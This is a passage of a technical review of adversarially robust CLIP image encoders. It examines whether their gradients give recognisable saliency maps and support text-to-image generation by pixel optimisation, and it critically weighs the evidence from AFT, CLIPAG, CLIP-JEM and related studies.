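An attacker can choose changes whose effects all add up, whereas the effects of random changes mostly cancel out. Under the l-infinity radius, the first model is 12 times as vulnerable as the second, but under the l2 radius they are equally vulnerable. Training against l-infinity attacks should therefore favour gradients concentrated on few pixels, whereas training against l2 attacks should not. Standard initialisation would give a neuron connected to all 150,528 input values weights of about 0.0026, so a weight of 0.001 is not unusually large.

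Real networks are not linear, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the derivation on small convolutional networks. They trained some on perturbed CIFAR-10 images and others with an explicit penalty on the gradient. For a given strength of training, the two methods gave nearly the same gradient size, accuracy and vulnerability. This held even when the training attack was PGD with seven steps, which can exploit more than the first-order effect. They measured vulnerability at 0.5% of the pixel range, a little over 1/255, so the agreement may be worse at 4/255. It may also be worse in a large transformer. Gradients were much larger on test images than on training images, so the effect of the penalty carries over only partly to new images.

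### The same argument for CLIP

Gong, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting the Visual Interpretability of CLIP via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, apply this reasoning to CLIP. They wanted clearer saliency maps, which are pictures of how much each part of an image affects a model's output. Their method, AFT, starts from the similarity between an image and a text t. With all embeddings scaled to length 1, it trains the image encoder φ to minimise

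$$\max_\delta\;\tfrac12\left(\psi(t)\cdot\bar\phi(x+\delta)-\psi(t)\cdot\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x)\right)^2-h(\delta).$$

Here $\bar\phi$ is the average embedding over copies of the image with a little random noise, and $\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}$ is the original encoder. The function h makes the attacker pay for large perturbations. To first order, the attack adds a penalty of $h^*(\omega g)$, where g is now the gradient of the noise-averaged similarity and ω is the difference between the two similarities before any attack. The function $h^*$ is the Fenchel conjugate of h:

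$$h^*(u)=\max_\delta\left(u\cdot\delta-h(\delta)\right).$$

If $h$ is zero inside the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ and infinite outside it, $h^*(u)$ is $\varepsilon\|u\|_1$, the same penalty as before. Other choices of $h$ produce other penalties, so in principle one can choose what kind of gradient to encourage and then derive the attack to train against.

Gong and colleagues chose a Huber penalty, a smoothed version of the l1 norm:

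$$h^*(u)=\varepsilon\sum_i H_\eta(u_i),\qquad H_\eta(u_i)=\begin{cases}u_i^2/(2\eta)&\text{if }|u_i|\le\eta\\|u_i|-\eta/2&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The matching attack limits the l-infinity norm of the perturbation δ to ε and also penalizes δ by $\frac{\eta}{2\varepsilon}\|\delta\|_2^2$. Most of the experiments used ε = 4/255 and η = 1/255.

They intended the penalty to make gradients sparse, but it favours sparsity only where the entries of ωg exceed η. Below that, it is a squared l2 norm. If ω is 0.1 and the gradient is that of either linear model in the table, all the entries of ωg are below 1/255, and the penalty is 0.003 for both models. An l1 penalty would be 0.24 for the first and 0.02 for the second. Small values of ω are likely in practice, because the training is meant to keep the two similarities close.

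The first-order step also has less support than the paper's theorem suggests. The theorem bounds the relative error in the attacker's best perturbation by $5/(2\mu\sigma^2)$, where σ is the standard deviation of the added noise and μ measures how strongly h curves. In the experiments, σ was 1/255 and μ was η/ε, or 1/4, so the bound is about 650,000, which is too large to be informative.

A simpler argument leads to the main conclusion. Approximating the similarity, rather than the squared loss, as linear gives a worst loss of $\frac12(\omega+\varepsilon\|g\|_1)^2$ within an l-infinity radius of ε. This penalises the l1 norm of the gradient even when ω is zero, where the first-order penalty of Gong and colleagues disappears. There is still good reason to expect smaller gradients, but less reason to credit the Huber penalty with any particular effect.

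The objective so far needs a text for every training image. To avoid this, Gong and colleagues use the same fact as the bound that Schlarmann and colleagues proved: a text's similarity to two image embeddings can differ by no more than the distance between them. For every text, therefore,

$$\tfrac12\left(\psi(t)\cdot\bar\phi(x+\delta)-\psi(t)\cdot\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x)\right)^2\le\tfrac12\left\|\bar\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x)\right\|_2^2.$$

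AFT minimises the right-hand side, which contains no text, minus h(δ). This differs from FARE's loss only in the noise, the scaling and h. The two methods also produce very similar encoders. For ViT-L/14 trained at 4/255, average clean accuracy on 13 datasets other than ImageNet was 61.0% with AFT and 61.2% with FARE, and robust accuracy at 4/255 was 33.1% with AFT and 32.4% with FARE. Findings about the gradients of one encoder therefore probably apply, roughly, to the other.

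### Why small gradients are not enough

The first-order account predicts small gradients and, for l-infinity training, perhaps sparse ones. Neither property makes a gradient recognisable. Saliency maps are usually rescaled for display, which hides the gradient's size. Sparsity doesn't determine where the weights lie, and a model with 1,000 weights scattered at random over the image is exactly as robust as one whose 1,000 weights trace the outline of a dog.

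CLIPAG is evidence against sparsity as the main cause. Its l2 training has no sparsity penalty, yet Ganz and Elad found its gradients recognisable. They also compared the l2 radius of 1.5 with an l-infinity radius of 2/255 in short training runs, and images generated with the two encoders had similar characteristics.

The CIFAR-10 experiments support the same conclusion. The ratio of a gradient's l1 norm to its l2 norm measures how widely the gradient is spread over the image. This ratio is 388 for the first linear model above and 32 for the second. In the networks of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, the ratio of the average l1 norm to the average l2 norm stayed almost the same whichever norm the training penalised and however strongly. Even the l1 penalty made gradients smaller without making them noticeably sparser.

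Ganz and colleagues also found the converse, that training classifiers to have recognisable gradients makes them more robust. The gain grew as alignment improved, and adding this objective to existing adversarial training methods made those more effective too. To first order, only the size of a gradient matters to an attacker, so one that looks like a dog is as useful as an equally large one that looks like noise. The training may also have shrunk the gradients, but the first-order account does not explain why it would.

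Srinivas and colleagues offer a further explanation, off-manifold robustness. They argue that a robust model responds less to changes that lead away from natural images than to changes that lead towards other natural images. They prove that, for very small perturbations, this is equivalent to the gradient resembling a natural change to the image. Classification requires some sensitivity to natural changes but none to other changes, so a robustness penalty can remove sensitivity to the other changes with little loss of accuracy. They confirmed the pattern in robust CIFAR-10 classifiers but did not prove that robust training must produce it.

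### Looking at CLIP's gradients

Ganz and Elad inspected the gradients of three ViT-B/32 encoders on ImageNet photographs and cartoons. They chose a text for each image and computed the gradient of the cosine similarity between the image and the text. The gradient from ordinary CLIP had no visible relation to the text and showed a strong blocky pattern, which they attribute to the transformer's patches.

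The second encoder was the same CLIP with randomised smoothing. Averaging the output over noisy copies of an image also averages the gradients, so parts that differ between copies tend to cancel, leaving those that recur. Smoothing reduced the blocks and brought out some features related to the text. The third encoder, CLIPAG, gave the clearest gradients.

Smoothing may have had less effect here than in earlier work because the underlying networks were trained differently. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* used a classifier trained on noisy images for its main experiments, whereas Ganz and Elad smoothed an ordinary CLIP and did not report the noise level. Their result therefore doesn't show that smoothing is inherently weaker than adversarial fine-tuning for CLIP.

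The comparison also has no encoder fine-tuned on the same captioned images without perturbations. Further training on captions could in principle change the gradients by itself, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. Ordinary CLIP had already trained on far more captioned images, and its gradients were still unrecognisable.

Ganz and Elad also used GradCAM, which produces a coarse heatmap of the image regions that matter for a given text. It multiplies the activations in one of the encoder's deep layers by the gradient of the image-text similarity with respect to those activations, and enlarges the result to the size of the image. In a ViT-B/32, the patches form only a 7-by-7 grid, so the heatmap can locate an object but not show its details. For four targets (a dog, a parrot, cars and a monkey), CLIPAG's heatmaps matched the object better than ordinary CLIP's.

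Ganz and Elad then attacked the same images with 20 PGD steps at an l-infinity radius of 8/255, to lower the similarity to a text such as "a cat" and raise the similarity to its negation, "not a cat". CLIPAG's heatmaps changed much less than ordinary CLIP's, which changed substantially. This is a little surprising, because a perturbation that uses the full radius has an l2 length of about 12, eight times the radius used to train CLIPAG. The attack may have been weak against CLIPAG, but they give no similarity scores that would settle this. The attack also depends on how the text encoder represents the word "not".

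Gong and colleagues report similar observations for AFT, mostly with a ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on ImageNet for two passes. The ordinary encoder's gradients looked random and hardly changed with the text. After fine-tuning, they highlighted the object named in the text, including on medical images and for object types absent from ImageNet's labels. The improvement was already clear at a radius of 1/255, which lowered ViT-L/14's average clean accuracy on other datasets by 2.8 points, compared with 12 points at 4/255. Larger radii gave more concise maps. A version of AFT that penalised groups of pixels together made the highlighted regions more compact and connected.

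These pictures are good evidence that robust CLIP encoders can have recognisable gradients. The contrast with ordinary CLIP on the same image and text is large, and two groups found it using different losses and data. However, a handful of hand-picked images can't show how often this happens, and authors may unknowingly favour the images that worked. Readers who already know the text may also see what it describes in a vague pattern. A gradient that just traced every edge in a photograph would look meaningful under almost any caption.

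A fairer inspection would draw images and texts at random, and ask people who haven't been told which text was used to pick it from several options. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* showed grids with randomly chosen starting images and target classes, but these were results of optimisation, not single gradients. No one has yet run the full test on CLIP's input gradients. The nearest evidence comes from automated scoring of saliency maps and from one small user study.

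### Measuring where the gradients fall

Gong and colleagues tested their maps on the ImageNet-Segmentation validation set, which has 12,419 images in 919 categories with each object's outline marked. With such a test, authors can't favour particular images and don't need people to judge the maps. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest value lies inside the object named in the text. The energy score is the share of the map's total brightness that falls inside the object. Average precision measures how well the map ranks the object's pixels above the background's, and overlap compares the highlighted area with the object's outline.

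They applied these measures to simple gradients (the unprocessed input gradients), GradCAM, and Grad-ECLIP, a newer method designed for CLIP's transformers. All figures below are percentages for the ViT-B/16 encoder used as a zero-shot classifier.

| Map | Encoder | Pointing game | Energy | Average precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | Ordinary CLIP | 25.8 | 31.3 | 34.5 | 2.2 |
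| Simple gradient | AFT | 71.2 | 54.0 | 59.9 | 4.3 |
| GradCAM | Ordinary CLIP | 51.0 | 43.7 | 49.2 | 16.2 |
| GradCAM | AFT | 74.0 | 63.8 | 62.3 | 19.4 |
| Grad-ECLIP | Ordinary CLIP | 86.6 | 60.5 | 76.8 | 25.7 |
| Grad-ECLIP | AFT | 87.4 | 62.8 | 78.3 | 28.0 |

The gain for simple gradients is large. A uniformly grey map would get an energy score equal to the object's share of the picture, which appears to be about a third on average, so ordinary CLIP's simple gradients probably locate the object no better than chance, while AFT's clearly do better. The overlap stays low because a gradient highlights scattered points and edges, leaving most of the object dark.

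On ordinary CLIP, Grad-ECLIP finds the object in 86.6% of images, more often than simple gradients or GradCAM do after AFT, so ordinary CLIP must already have usable information about where the object is. Gong and colleagues suggest that ordinary CLIP relies on patterns that are obscure to people, and that AFT makes it use more human concepts. The Grad-ECLIP results fit better with the weaker claim that AFT makes the raw gradient a much better guide to information the encoder already had.

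The pointing game is also a weak test of whether a map depends on the text. ImageNet photographs tend to centre on one object, so a map that always highlighted the main object would score well regardless of the text. A stronger test would use photographs with several outlined objects, with each object's name as the text in turn.

The results are much weaker for larger encoders. Gong and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-L/14 on COCO, and its simple gradients scored only 28.9% in the pointing game and 31.9% for energy. On ImageNet-Segmentation, AFT scored 33.2% and FARE 30.1%, which suggests that this comparison also used ViT-L/14. These scores are close to the apparent chance level, even though the example maps for ViT-L/14 look cleaner after fine-tuning. GradCAM scored far higher, at 74.3% for AFT and 70.1% for FARE. The evidence for well-placed raw gradients is therefore much stronger for ViT-B/16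 than for ViT-L/14, the size that LLaVA uses. Gong and colleagues also scored LLaVA's attention maps on 144 images, and AFT raised the number of hits from 8 to 11.

When Gong and colleagues trained the ViT-L/14 with COCO's captions in the loss instead of the text-free bound, the pointing score of its simple gradients rose from 28.9% to 49.1%. GradCAM's score fell slightly, from 60.4% to 58.0%, and average clean accuracy on the other datasets dropped from 57.5% to 48.9%. CLIPAG also trains on captions, which may be one reason its gradients look so clear. It uses a much larger and more varied collection than COCO, which should reduce the loss of accuracy.

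A classifier might legitimately use the background, so a good map need not match the object's outline. A test called "remove and retrain" doesn't assume that it should. The test deletes the pixels that a map ranks highest, trains a new network on the altered images and measures how far accuracy falls. A new network is needed because an existing one might fail simply because it has never seen images with missing pixels. Gong and colleagues found that accuracy fell more with AFT's maps than with ordinary CLIP's on a ten-class subset of ImageNet and two other datasets, and more than with FARE's on the two datasets where they made that comparison. This shows that the highlighted pixels carry information about the class, but not that CLIP itself relied on them, since the accuracy is that of a different network.

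GradCAM maps also changed less for AFT than for ordinary CLIP when random noise was added to the image. At a noise level of 9/255, the structural similarity between the maps before and after was 98.6% for AFT and 70.6% for ordinary CLIP. Stability is useful in an explanation, but this score alone doesn't show that a map is informative, because a map that was the same for every image would score 100%.

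Their user study is the only one of these tests with independent raters. Twenty people each saw 20 photographs, ten for each encoder. Each photograph came with four GradCAM maps, one for each of four classes whose names were hidden, and participants had to choose the map for the correct class. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Participants succeeded 73% of the time with ordinary CLIP and 74% with AFT when the encoder had classified the photograph correctly. For misclassified photographs, the rates were 40% with ordinary CLIP and 65% with AFT.

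The second difference is interesting, but it comes from five photographs per encoder, so a few easy ones could account for much of it. Participants also tended to choose the sparsest map, so they may have been responding to tidiness as much as to content. Because they judged GradCAM heatmaps, the study provides little evidence about whether people can recognise a caption in a raw gradient.

Srinivas and colleagues measure more directly whether a gradient looks right. They use a diffusion model to estimate the pixel changes that would make an image more typical of its class, then compare the gradient with that estimate. They score the similarity with LPIPS, a perceptual metric based on a neural network's activations. On CIFAR-10, the similarity rose as they trained classifiers to be more robust, peaked at an intermediate level of robustness and then fell along with accuracy. Robust classifiers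 for small ImageNet images showed the same pattern. The measure works on any number of images without anyone choosing or viewing them, but it relies on a diffusion model and a perceptual metric to stand in for human judgement.

If CLIP behaves the same way, the most robust encoder won't have the most recognisable gradients. AFT's results hint at this, as the match between individual neurons and words improved with the training radius only up to 4/255. A diffusion model conditioned on captions instead of classes would allow the same comparison for CLIP's input gradients.

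## Generating images from text by optimising pixels

Generating an image means starting from noise or a plain colour and following the gradient of the image's similarity to a text for tens or thousands of steps. This is a harder test of an encoder than inspecting one gradient, because most of the intermediate images look nothing like photographs, and robust training does not cover such images. CLIPAG trained on perturbations of l2 length up to 1.5, but a photograph whose pixel values typically differ from mid-grey by 0.25 is at an l2 distance of about 97 from a plain grey image. Only experiments can show whether the method produces recognisable pictures and how much the encoder contributes to them.

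### CLIPAG's procedure

Ganz and Elad begin with a rough guess at the colours. They shrank the images in Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, to 16 by 16 pixels and fitted a Gaussian distribution to each class. For a new text, they draw random images from every class's distribution, enlarge them to 224 by 224 pixels and keep the one that CLIP rates most similar to the text. This starting image is mostly coloured blobs.

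They then repeat one update 1,000 times. Each update makes several copies of the current image and alters each copy at random, for example by cropping or shifting it. CLIPAG embeds these augmented views, and the update changes the pixels to raise the average similarity between the views and the text. With m views $A_1(x_k),\dots,A_m(x_k)$ of the image $x_k$, and leaving aside how the optimiser adapts its step size α, one update is

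$$x_{k+1}=x_k+\alpha\,\nabla_x\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos\left(\phi(A_j(x_k)),\psi(t)\right).$$

Averaging the similarity over shifted and cropped views favours shapes that raise it in many views over patterns that raise it only at one exact position. The loss has no other term, whereas many earlier CLIP-based tools also needed a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels or a specially designed loss.

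Halfway through a run, the image already contains most of its large features, and the remaining steps mainly add detail. Starting from random noise also gave meaningful results. When Ganz and Elad put "oil painting of" or "a graffiti of" before a prompt, the style changed to match, although CLIPAG had trained mostly on natural images. These are examples rather than measurements, but they suggest that the gradients reflect more than the prompt's main noun.

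### Swapping the encoder in CLIPDraw

The cleanest comparison between CLIPAG and ordinary CLIP uses CLIPDraw, an older program that makes drawings by adjusting smooth curves. CLIPDraw has no generative model, so everything it draws depends on the encoder's gradients. It normally uses augmented views, because drawings made without them often scored well but were unrecognisable to people.

Ganz and Elad ran CLIPDraw on 100 artistic prompts written by ChatGPT, with ordinary CLIP and then with CLIPAG, keeping all other settings the same. For each drawing, they used two other CLIP models to find the most similar of the 100 prompts and checked whether it was the one used to make the drawing. Random guessing would be right 1% of the time. They also rated the drawings' aesthetics from 1 to 10 using a CLIP model with an added layer trained on human ratings of photographs.

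| Encoder | Augmented views | Aesthetic score | Right prompt, ConvNeXt judge | Right prompt, ViT-H/14 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | No | 3.70 | 2% | 1% |
| CLIPAG | No | 3.98 | 19% | 32% |
| Ordinary CLIP | Yes | 4.14 | 31% | 70% |
| CLIPAG | Yes | 4.31 | 52% | 72% |

Without augmented views, the drawings made with ordinary CLIP did no better than chance, while those made with CLIPAG did far better. With 100 drawings, the gap is too large to be sampling error. However, the encoders may differ in more than robustness. CLIPAG began as a model trained on LAION-2B, a collection of captioned web images, whereas the encoder that came with CLIPDraw was probably OpenAI's. Both judges were also trained on LAION images, which might favour CLIPAG slightly.

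The results in the lower half of the table favour CLIPAG less. Augmented views alone raised ordinary CLIP from 1% to 70% with the ViT-H/14 judge, more than twice what CLIPAG reached without them. With augmented views, switching to CLIPAG added 21 points with one judge and 2 with the other. Robustness clearly helps when nothing else constrains the optimisation, but it is less clear how much it helps when another constraint is already in place.

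Two other tools fit this pattern. VQGAN+CLIP adjusts the internal code of a pretrained image generator, which restricts it to fairly natural pictures. On 100 captions from COCO, a set of captioned photographs, replacing ordinary CLIP with CLIPAG raised the average similarity from 33.4 to 34.3 (cosine similarity times 100). CLIPStyler repaints a photograph in a style described in text, using a small network trained for each image. When Ganz and Elad removed that network, ordinary CLIP failed completely, while CLIPAG still produced usable results.

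### CLIPAG's pictures and their faults

In a larger test of the pixel-based procedure, Ganz and Elad generated 30,000 images from COCO captions. CLIPAG's Fréchet Inception Distance (FID, where lower is better) was 42.3, compared with 27.5 for DALL-E, a 12-billion-parameter generator from 2021, and 12.2 for the diffusion model GLIDE. CLIPAG did slightly better than DALL-E on the Inception Score, 18.7 against 17.9. Its CLIPScore, another average image-text similarity, was 34.7, above the 33.2 of the generator CogView.

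This is a respectable result for a network of about 150 million parameters that was not trained to generate images. But the test did not run ordinary CLIP through the same procedure, so it measures how good the images are without showing how much robustness contributed.

Many of the pictures look like cartoons or paintings, which Ganz and Elad suggest is why the FID is weak. Words such as "magical" in a prompt may encourage this style. A cartoon can match its caption and still worsen the FID when the reference images are photographs. Other pictures do not match their captions, including some of ordinary scenes such as a kitchen.

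The optimisation also sometimes writes words from the caption into the picture. An image for a prompt about a vibrant fiesta contained a rough spelling of "fiesta", and others contained "town" and "tower". CLIP learned from web images whose visible text often matches their captions, so drawing a word from the caption is an effective way to raise the similarity. Robust training does not prevent this, because it targets small perturbations and large letters are a bigger change.

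### CLIP-JEM: training on generated images

Ganz and Elad (2024), in *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP*, returned to the problem with a model called CLIP-JEM. They considered CLIPAG's pictures unrealistic, and took its need for augmented views as a sign that its gradients were not informative enough. Their remedy comes from energy-based models, which assign every input an energy and treat low energy as high probability. CLIP-JEM defines the energy of an image I and a text T as the negative of their cosine similarity:

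$$E(I,T)=-\cos(\phi(I),\psi(T)),\qquad p(I,T)=\frac{e^{-E(I,T)}}{Z}.$$

The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. It doesn't affect the gradient with respect to the image, so there is no need to compute it.

Training lowers the energy of real images with their captions and raises the energy of "negatives", which are images that the current encoder wrongly rates as good matches. To find a negative for a caption, the training procedure generates one. It starts from random noise and takes 50 steps that raise the similarity to the caption, with a little noise added before each gradient. The encoder then has to pick out each caption's real image from all the real and generated images in the batch. For caption k, the loss is in effect

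$$-\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(I_k),\psi(T_k))/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(\phi(I_j),\psi(T_k))/\tau}+\sum_j e^{\cos(\phi(\tilde I_j),\psi(T_k))/\tau}},$$

where $\tilde I_j$ are the generated images. If a generated image for caption k is unrealistic but scores highly, it makes the denominator large, and training lowers its score. As the encoder improves, the optimisation has to produce better images to reach the same score.

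Earlier energy-based classifiers saved computation by storing thousands of negatives and refining them repeatedly. That works for a fixed list of classes, but the same caption almost never appears twice in a large web collection. CLIP-JEM therefore generates new negatives each time and uses AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each pixel value, so that 50 steps are enough.

The second part of the loss is adversarial training as in CLIPAG, where the attack lowers the similarity between an image and its own caption and training raises it. (One sentence in the paper describes the attack as raising the similarity, but in the equation and training algorithm the attack lowers it.) The attack takes five steps within a radius of 3, presumably in the l2 norm, which would be twice CLIPAG's radius. The energy loss has a weight of 0.1 in the total loss.

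Adversarial training corrects low scores on good images, while the energy loss corrects high scores on bad ones. The energy loss also trains the encoder on images far from any photograph. Much of pixel optimisation takes place on such images, and adversarial training does not directly constrain their scores.

Ganz and Elad trained four encoders of different sizes for 20,000 steps on DataComp's captioned web images, keeping the text encoder frozen. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. To generate a picture, they start from random noise and take 50 steps without augmented views, which takes 1.4 to 4.5 seconds on one GPU. For comparison, they trained a new CLIPAG model by leaving out the energy loss. The table gives results for 30,000 images generated from COCO captions. CLIPSIM is the average image-text similarity, measured with a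 ViT-B/32 CLIP model and multiplied by 100.

| Model and encoder | Encoder parameters | Augmented views | FID | CLIPSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPAG, ConvNeXt-L | 200M | No | 82.0 | 30.3 |
| CLIPAG, ConvNeXt-L | 200M | Yes | 47.6 | 33.4 |
| CLIP-JEM, ViT-B/32 | 88M | No | 68.3 | 34.5 |
| CLIP-JEM, ConvNeXt-B | 88M | No | 34.8 | 31.6 |
| CLIP-JEM, ConvNeXt-L | 200M | No | 26.7 | 31.7 |
| CLIP-JEM, ConvNeXt-XXL | 846M | No | 23.4 | 33.5 |

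With the ConvNeXt-L encoder, the energy loss reduced the FID from 82.0 to 26.7, a larger improvement than CLIPAG got from augmented views. Adversarial training alone therefore leaves much room for improvement in realism. Larger encoders did better, and the largest came close to an unguided latent diffusion model (23.3) but was still far behind the guided version (12.6) and GigaGAN (9.1).

The architecture also made a large difference. The ViT-B/32 and ConvNeXt-B encoders have the same number of parameters and were trained with the same losses, but their FIDs differ by 33.5 points. The transformer's images showed a grid left by its patches, and Ganz and Elad suggest that convolution is better suited to natural images. CLIPAG had shown smaller differences in short training runs, where a ViT-B/16 left fine artefacts in the images and a ConvNeXt oversaturated the colours. Results for one robust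 encoder may therefore not hold for another with a different architecture.

Ganz and Elad also trained the same model briefly with each loss alone and compared pictures for 16 captions. The energy loss alone produced nothing meaningful, adversarial training alone produced meaningful but unrealistic pictures, and the combination looked best. The test was small, and the energy loss alone might have produced meaningful pictures with longer training, but the results suggest that recognisable content depends on adversarial training and that the energy loss adds realism.

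### Composition and guidance

A generator should also combine the parts of a caption correctly, as in "a blue bowl beside a red cup". Ganz and Elad tested this with T2I-CompBench, which covers colours, shapes, textures, spatial relations, non-spatial relations and complex prompts. The benchmark uses other neural networks to score the images from 0 to 1.

| Model | Colour | Shape | Texture | Spatial | Other relations | Complex | Average |
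|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.507 | 0.422 | 0.492 | 0.134 | 0.313 | 0.339 | 0.368 |
| Attend-and-Excite | 0.640 | 0.452 | 0.596 | 0.146 | 0.311 | 0.340 | 0.414 |
| CLIP-JEM, ConvNeXt-XXL | 0.567 | 0.502 | 0.613 | 0.084 | 0.321 | 0.313 | 0.400 |

CLIP-JEM has a higher average score than Stable Diffusion 2, mainly because it matches colours, shapes and textures to the right objects more often. It also scores higher than two methods designed to help Stable Diffusion 2 with composition, but not higher than a third, Attend-and-Excite. The colour, shape and texture scores come from a question-answering model, so they are better evidence than the "other relations" score, which comes from CLIP.

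CLIP-JEM's main weakness is spatial relations, on which it scored only 0.026 with ViT-B/32. Ganz and Elad attribute this to the original CLIP, which is known to represent spatial relations poorly. CLIP-JEM also produces similar images from different random starts with the same prompt, probably because the procedure optimises for a high score instead of sampling from the whole distribution.

The same gradients can steer a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image by repeatedly estimating the finished picture. Ganz and Elad took models trained on ImageNet without any text input. At each of 25 steps, they adjusted the estimate $\hat x_0$ before continuing:

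$$\hat x_0\leftarrow\hat x_0+s\,\nabla_{\hat x_0}\cos\left(\phi(\hat x_0),\psi(T)\right).$$

The number s sets the strength of the guidance. From the same random start, the guided models produced pictures that matched the text, while the unguided ones produced unrelated pictures. The evidence is a handful of examples that compare guidance only with no guidance, so they don't show that a robust encoder guides better than ordinary CLIP.

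Ganz and Elad did make that comparison in CLIPDraw and VQGAN+CLIP, again by eye. Without augmented views, CLIP-JEM succeeded in both tools, while ordinary CLIP failed. CLIP-JEM's results without the views looked about as good as ordinary CLIP's with them, so its main practical benefit in these tools may be that it needs less computation.

### Starting from a grey image

Croce and colleagues used a much simpler method. They started from a mid-grey image with faint noise and ran 500 steps of APGD, a version of PGD that sets its step sizes automatically, to increase the image's similarity to a text. They used no augmented views and required only that pixel values stay valid and that the image stay within an l2 distance of 100 from its starting point.

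Optimising pixels to match a text prompt produced mostly noise with an ordinary ConvNeXt-B encoder. With the FARE and TeCoA versions of the encoder, the images contained clearly recognisable features from the text, including famous paintings and public figures. Both versions had been fine-tuned only on ImageNet photographs, at an l-infinity radius of 4/255. The FARE result is more informative because FARE's fine-tuning uses no text or labels, so the knowledge of what a named painting looks like must have come from the original CLIP. Fine-tuning only made that knowledge accessible to a simple optimiser.

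Croce and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a procedure modelled on CLIPAG's, using 1,000 steps and 32 augmented views per step. This time ordinary CLIP also produced interpretable images. The researchers judged the robust encoders' images to be better in the examples they generated, mainly because those images had much less fine-grained noise.

They still preferred the plain version for studying the encoder. CLIP normally embeds one unaltered image, so optimising an image over many altered views is a slightly different test of which images the encoder embeds close to the text.

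### Recognisable images from ordinary CLIP

If augmented views are enough to get recognisable images from ordinary CLIP, then recognisable images alone are not evidence that an encoder is robust. This is the main objection to treating generation as a special property of robust encoders, and two other studies strengthen it.

Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, generated images from ordinary CLIP models, mostly a ViT-B/16, by adding assumptions about natural images to the optimisation. They applied random rotations, shifts, and changes of scale and colour, added noise, and penalised large differences between neighbouring pixels. They raised the resolution from 64 by 64 to 128 and then 224 over 3,400 steps. The results included recognisable faces of actors and a panda mixing chemicals. Several other CLIP models could also blend concepts in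 this way.

Image quality depended heavily on how the encoder was trained. When Kazemi and colleagues inverted three ResNet-50 CLIP models, the one trained on OpenAI's 400 million image-text pairs gave much better images than those trained on 12 or 15 million pairs. The image priors were the same, so the differences must come from the encoders. But the datasets differ in more than size, so this doesn't prove that scale is the cause.

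The generated images also reproduced known weaknesses of CLIP. A prompt about a big dog chasing a small kitten produced a big kitten chasing a small dog, which suggests that CLIP treats a caption partly as an unordered collection of words. A second CLIP model classified 98 of 100 images generated from "A successful student in university" as showing a man. Innocuous prompts, including "A beautiful landscape", sometimes produced images that a safety checker flagged as sexual. The checker flagged 94 of 100 images generated from one actress's name with OpenAI's model, and 43 of 100 with a model of the same design trained on LAION-2B. Kazemi and colleagues see the flagged images as a sign of poorly filtered training data, which is plausible, but the exact rates depend on a checker that relies on CLIP embeddings.

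Fort and Whitaker rely on a different prior. As described earlier, their Direct Ascent Synthesis builds an image from layers $P_r$ at many resolutions r and optimises all of them together:

$$I=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\tanh\Big(\sum_r\mathrm{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big).$$

The tanh function keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1. The sum can represent any image that a single full-resolution layer can, so the method does not rule out adversarial noise. The method works by affecting how much each kind of pattern changes in one optimisation step.

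Suppose we enlarge the layers by copying pixels into blocks, and leave out the tanh. Each value in the 4-by-4 layer then controls a block of 56 by 56 pixels, and its gradient is the sum of the gradients of those 3,136 pixels. If those gradients are all equal, one step changes the block 3,136 times as much through this layer as through the full-resolution layer. If they alternate in sign from one pixel to the next, they sum to about zero and the coarse layer barely changes. Large shapes therefore form faster than pixel-level noise.

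Fort and Whitaker compared three versions of the procedure on one example. Optimising the pixels directly gave an adversarial pattern. Adding augmentations and averaging over three CLIP models gave some structure but no coherent picture. Adding the layers as well gave a natural-looking picture. They report that neither the layers nor the augmentations are enough alone. One model could replace the three with little loss of quality, but some CLIP models worked badly for no obvious reason.

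They also point out that the distribution of coarse and fine detail in their images matches that of natural photographs. This is weaker evidence about CLIP than it may seem, because the procedure favours coarse patterns whichever encoder is used. The content of the pictures is better evidence, since nothing in the layers specifies what a volcano looks like, so that information must come from ordinary CLIP.

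Spelled-out words appear in these images too. To suppress them, Fort and Whitaker subtract the image's similarity to the phrase "Optical Character Recognition", with a weight of 0.3 or 0.6. The words in CLIPAG's images therefore come from CLIP's similarity score, not from robust training.

### What robustness adds to these priors

Ordinary and robust encoders both contain the information needed to generate an image from a caption. In an ordinary encoder, the gradient mixes useful directions with others that raise the similarity through patterns meaningless to people. Augmented views and multi-resolution layers suppress many of these other directions during optimisation without changing the encoder, while robust training changes the encoder to reduce them. This agrees with the evidence from saliency maps, where better methods could locate objects using ordinary CLIP although its raw gradients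 could not.

The clearest benefit of robustness is that much simpler procedures work. Without augmented views, Croce and colleagues needed 500 gradient computations per picture. Their version with 32 views and 1,000 steps needed 32,000, and Fort and Whitaker needed 9,600 for 100 steps with 32 views and three models. A simple procedure also makes a picture easier to interpret, since fewer of its features can come from the prior.

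Some evidence suggests that robustness still helps when both encoders use the same prior. The robust encoders of Croce and colleagues gave less noisy pictures than ordinary CLIP with the same 32 views, and CLIPDraw results improved clearly according to one of the two judges but hardly at all according to the other. Both comparisons use augmented views, so they don't show how much a robust encoder would add to the stronger multi-resolution prior. Running Direct Ascent Synthesis with CLIPAG or a FARE encoder, and again with the ordinary model it came from, would test that.

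Robustness alone does not seem to make generated images realistic. In tests with a ConvNeXt-L encoder, CLIPAG's FID was 82.0 without augmented views and 47.6 with them. CLIP-JEM reached 26.7 because its training also used its own poor images, so its success is only partly evidence about adversarial robustness.

### Why another CLIP model is a weak judge

Many of the figures above are one CLIP model's scores for images optimised against another. These scores measure nearly the same thing as the optimisation objective, and they can rise without the picture improving. Ganz and Elad showed this with ordinary CLIP, which gave images of pure noise an average similarity of 0.203 to a set of texts. Perturbations of at most 2/255 raised the average to 0.304, about the same as the 0.303 scored by the outputs of Imagic, a good image-editing model.

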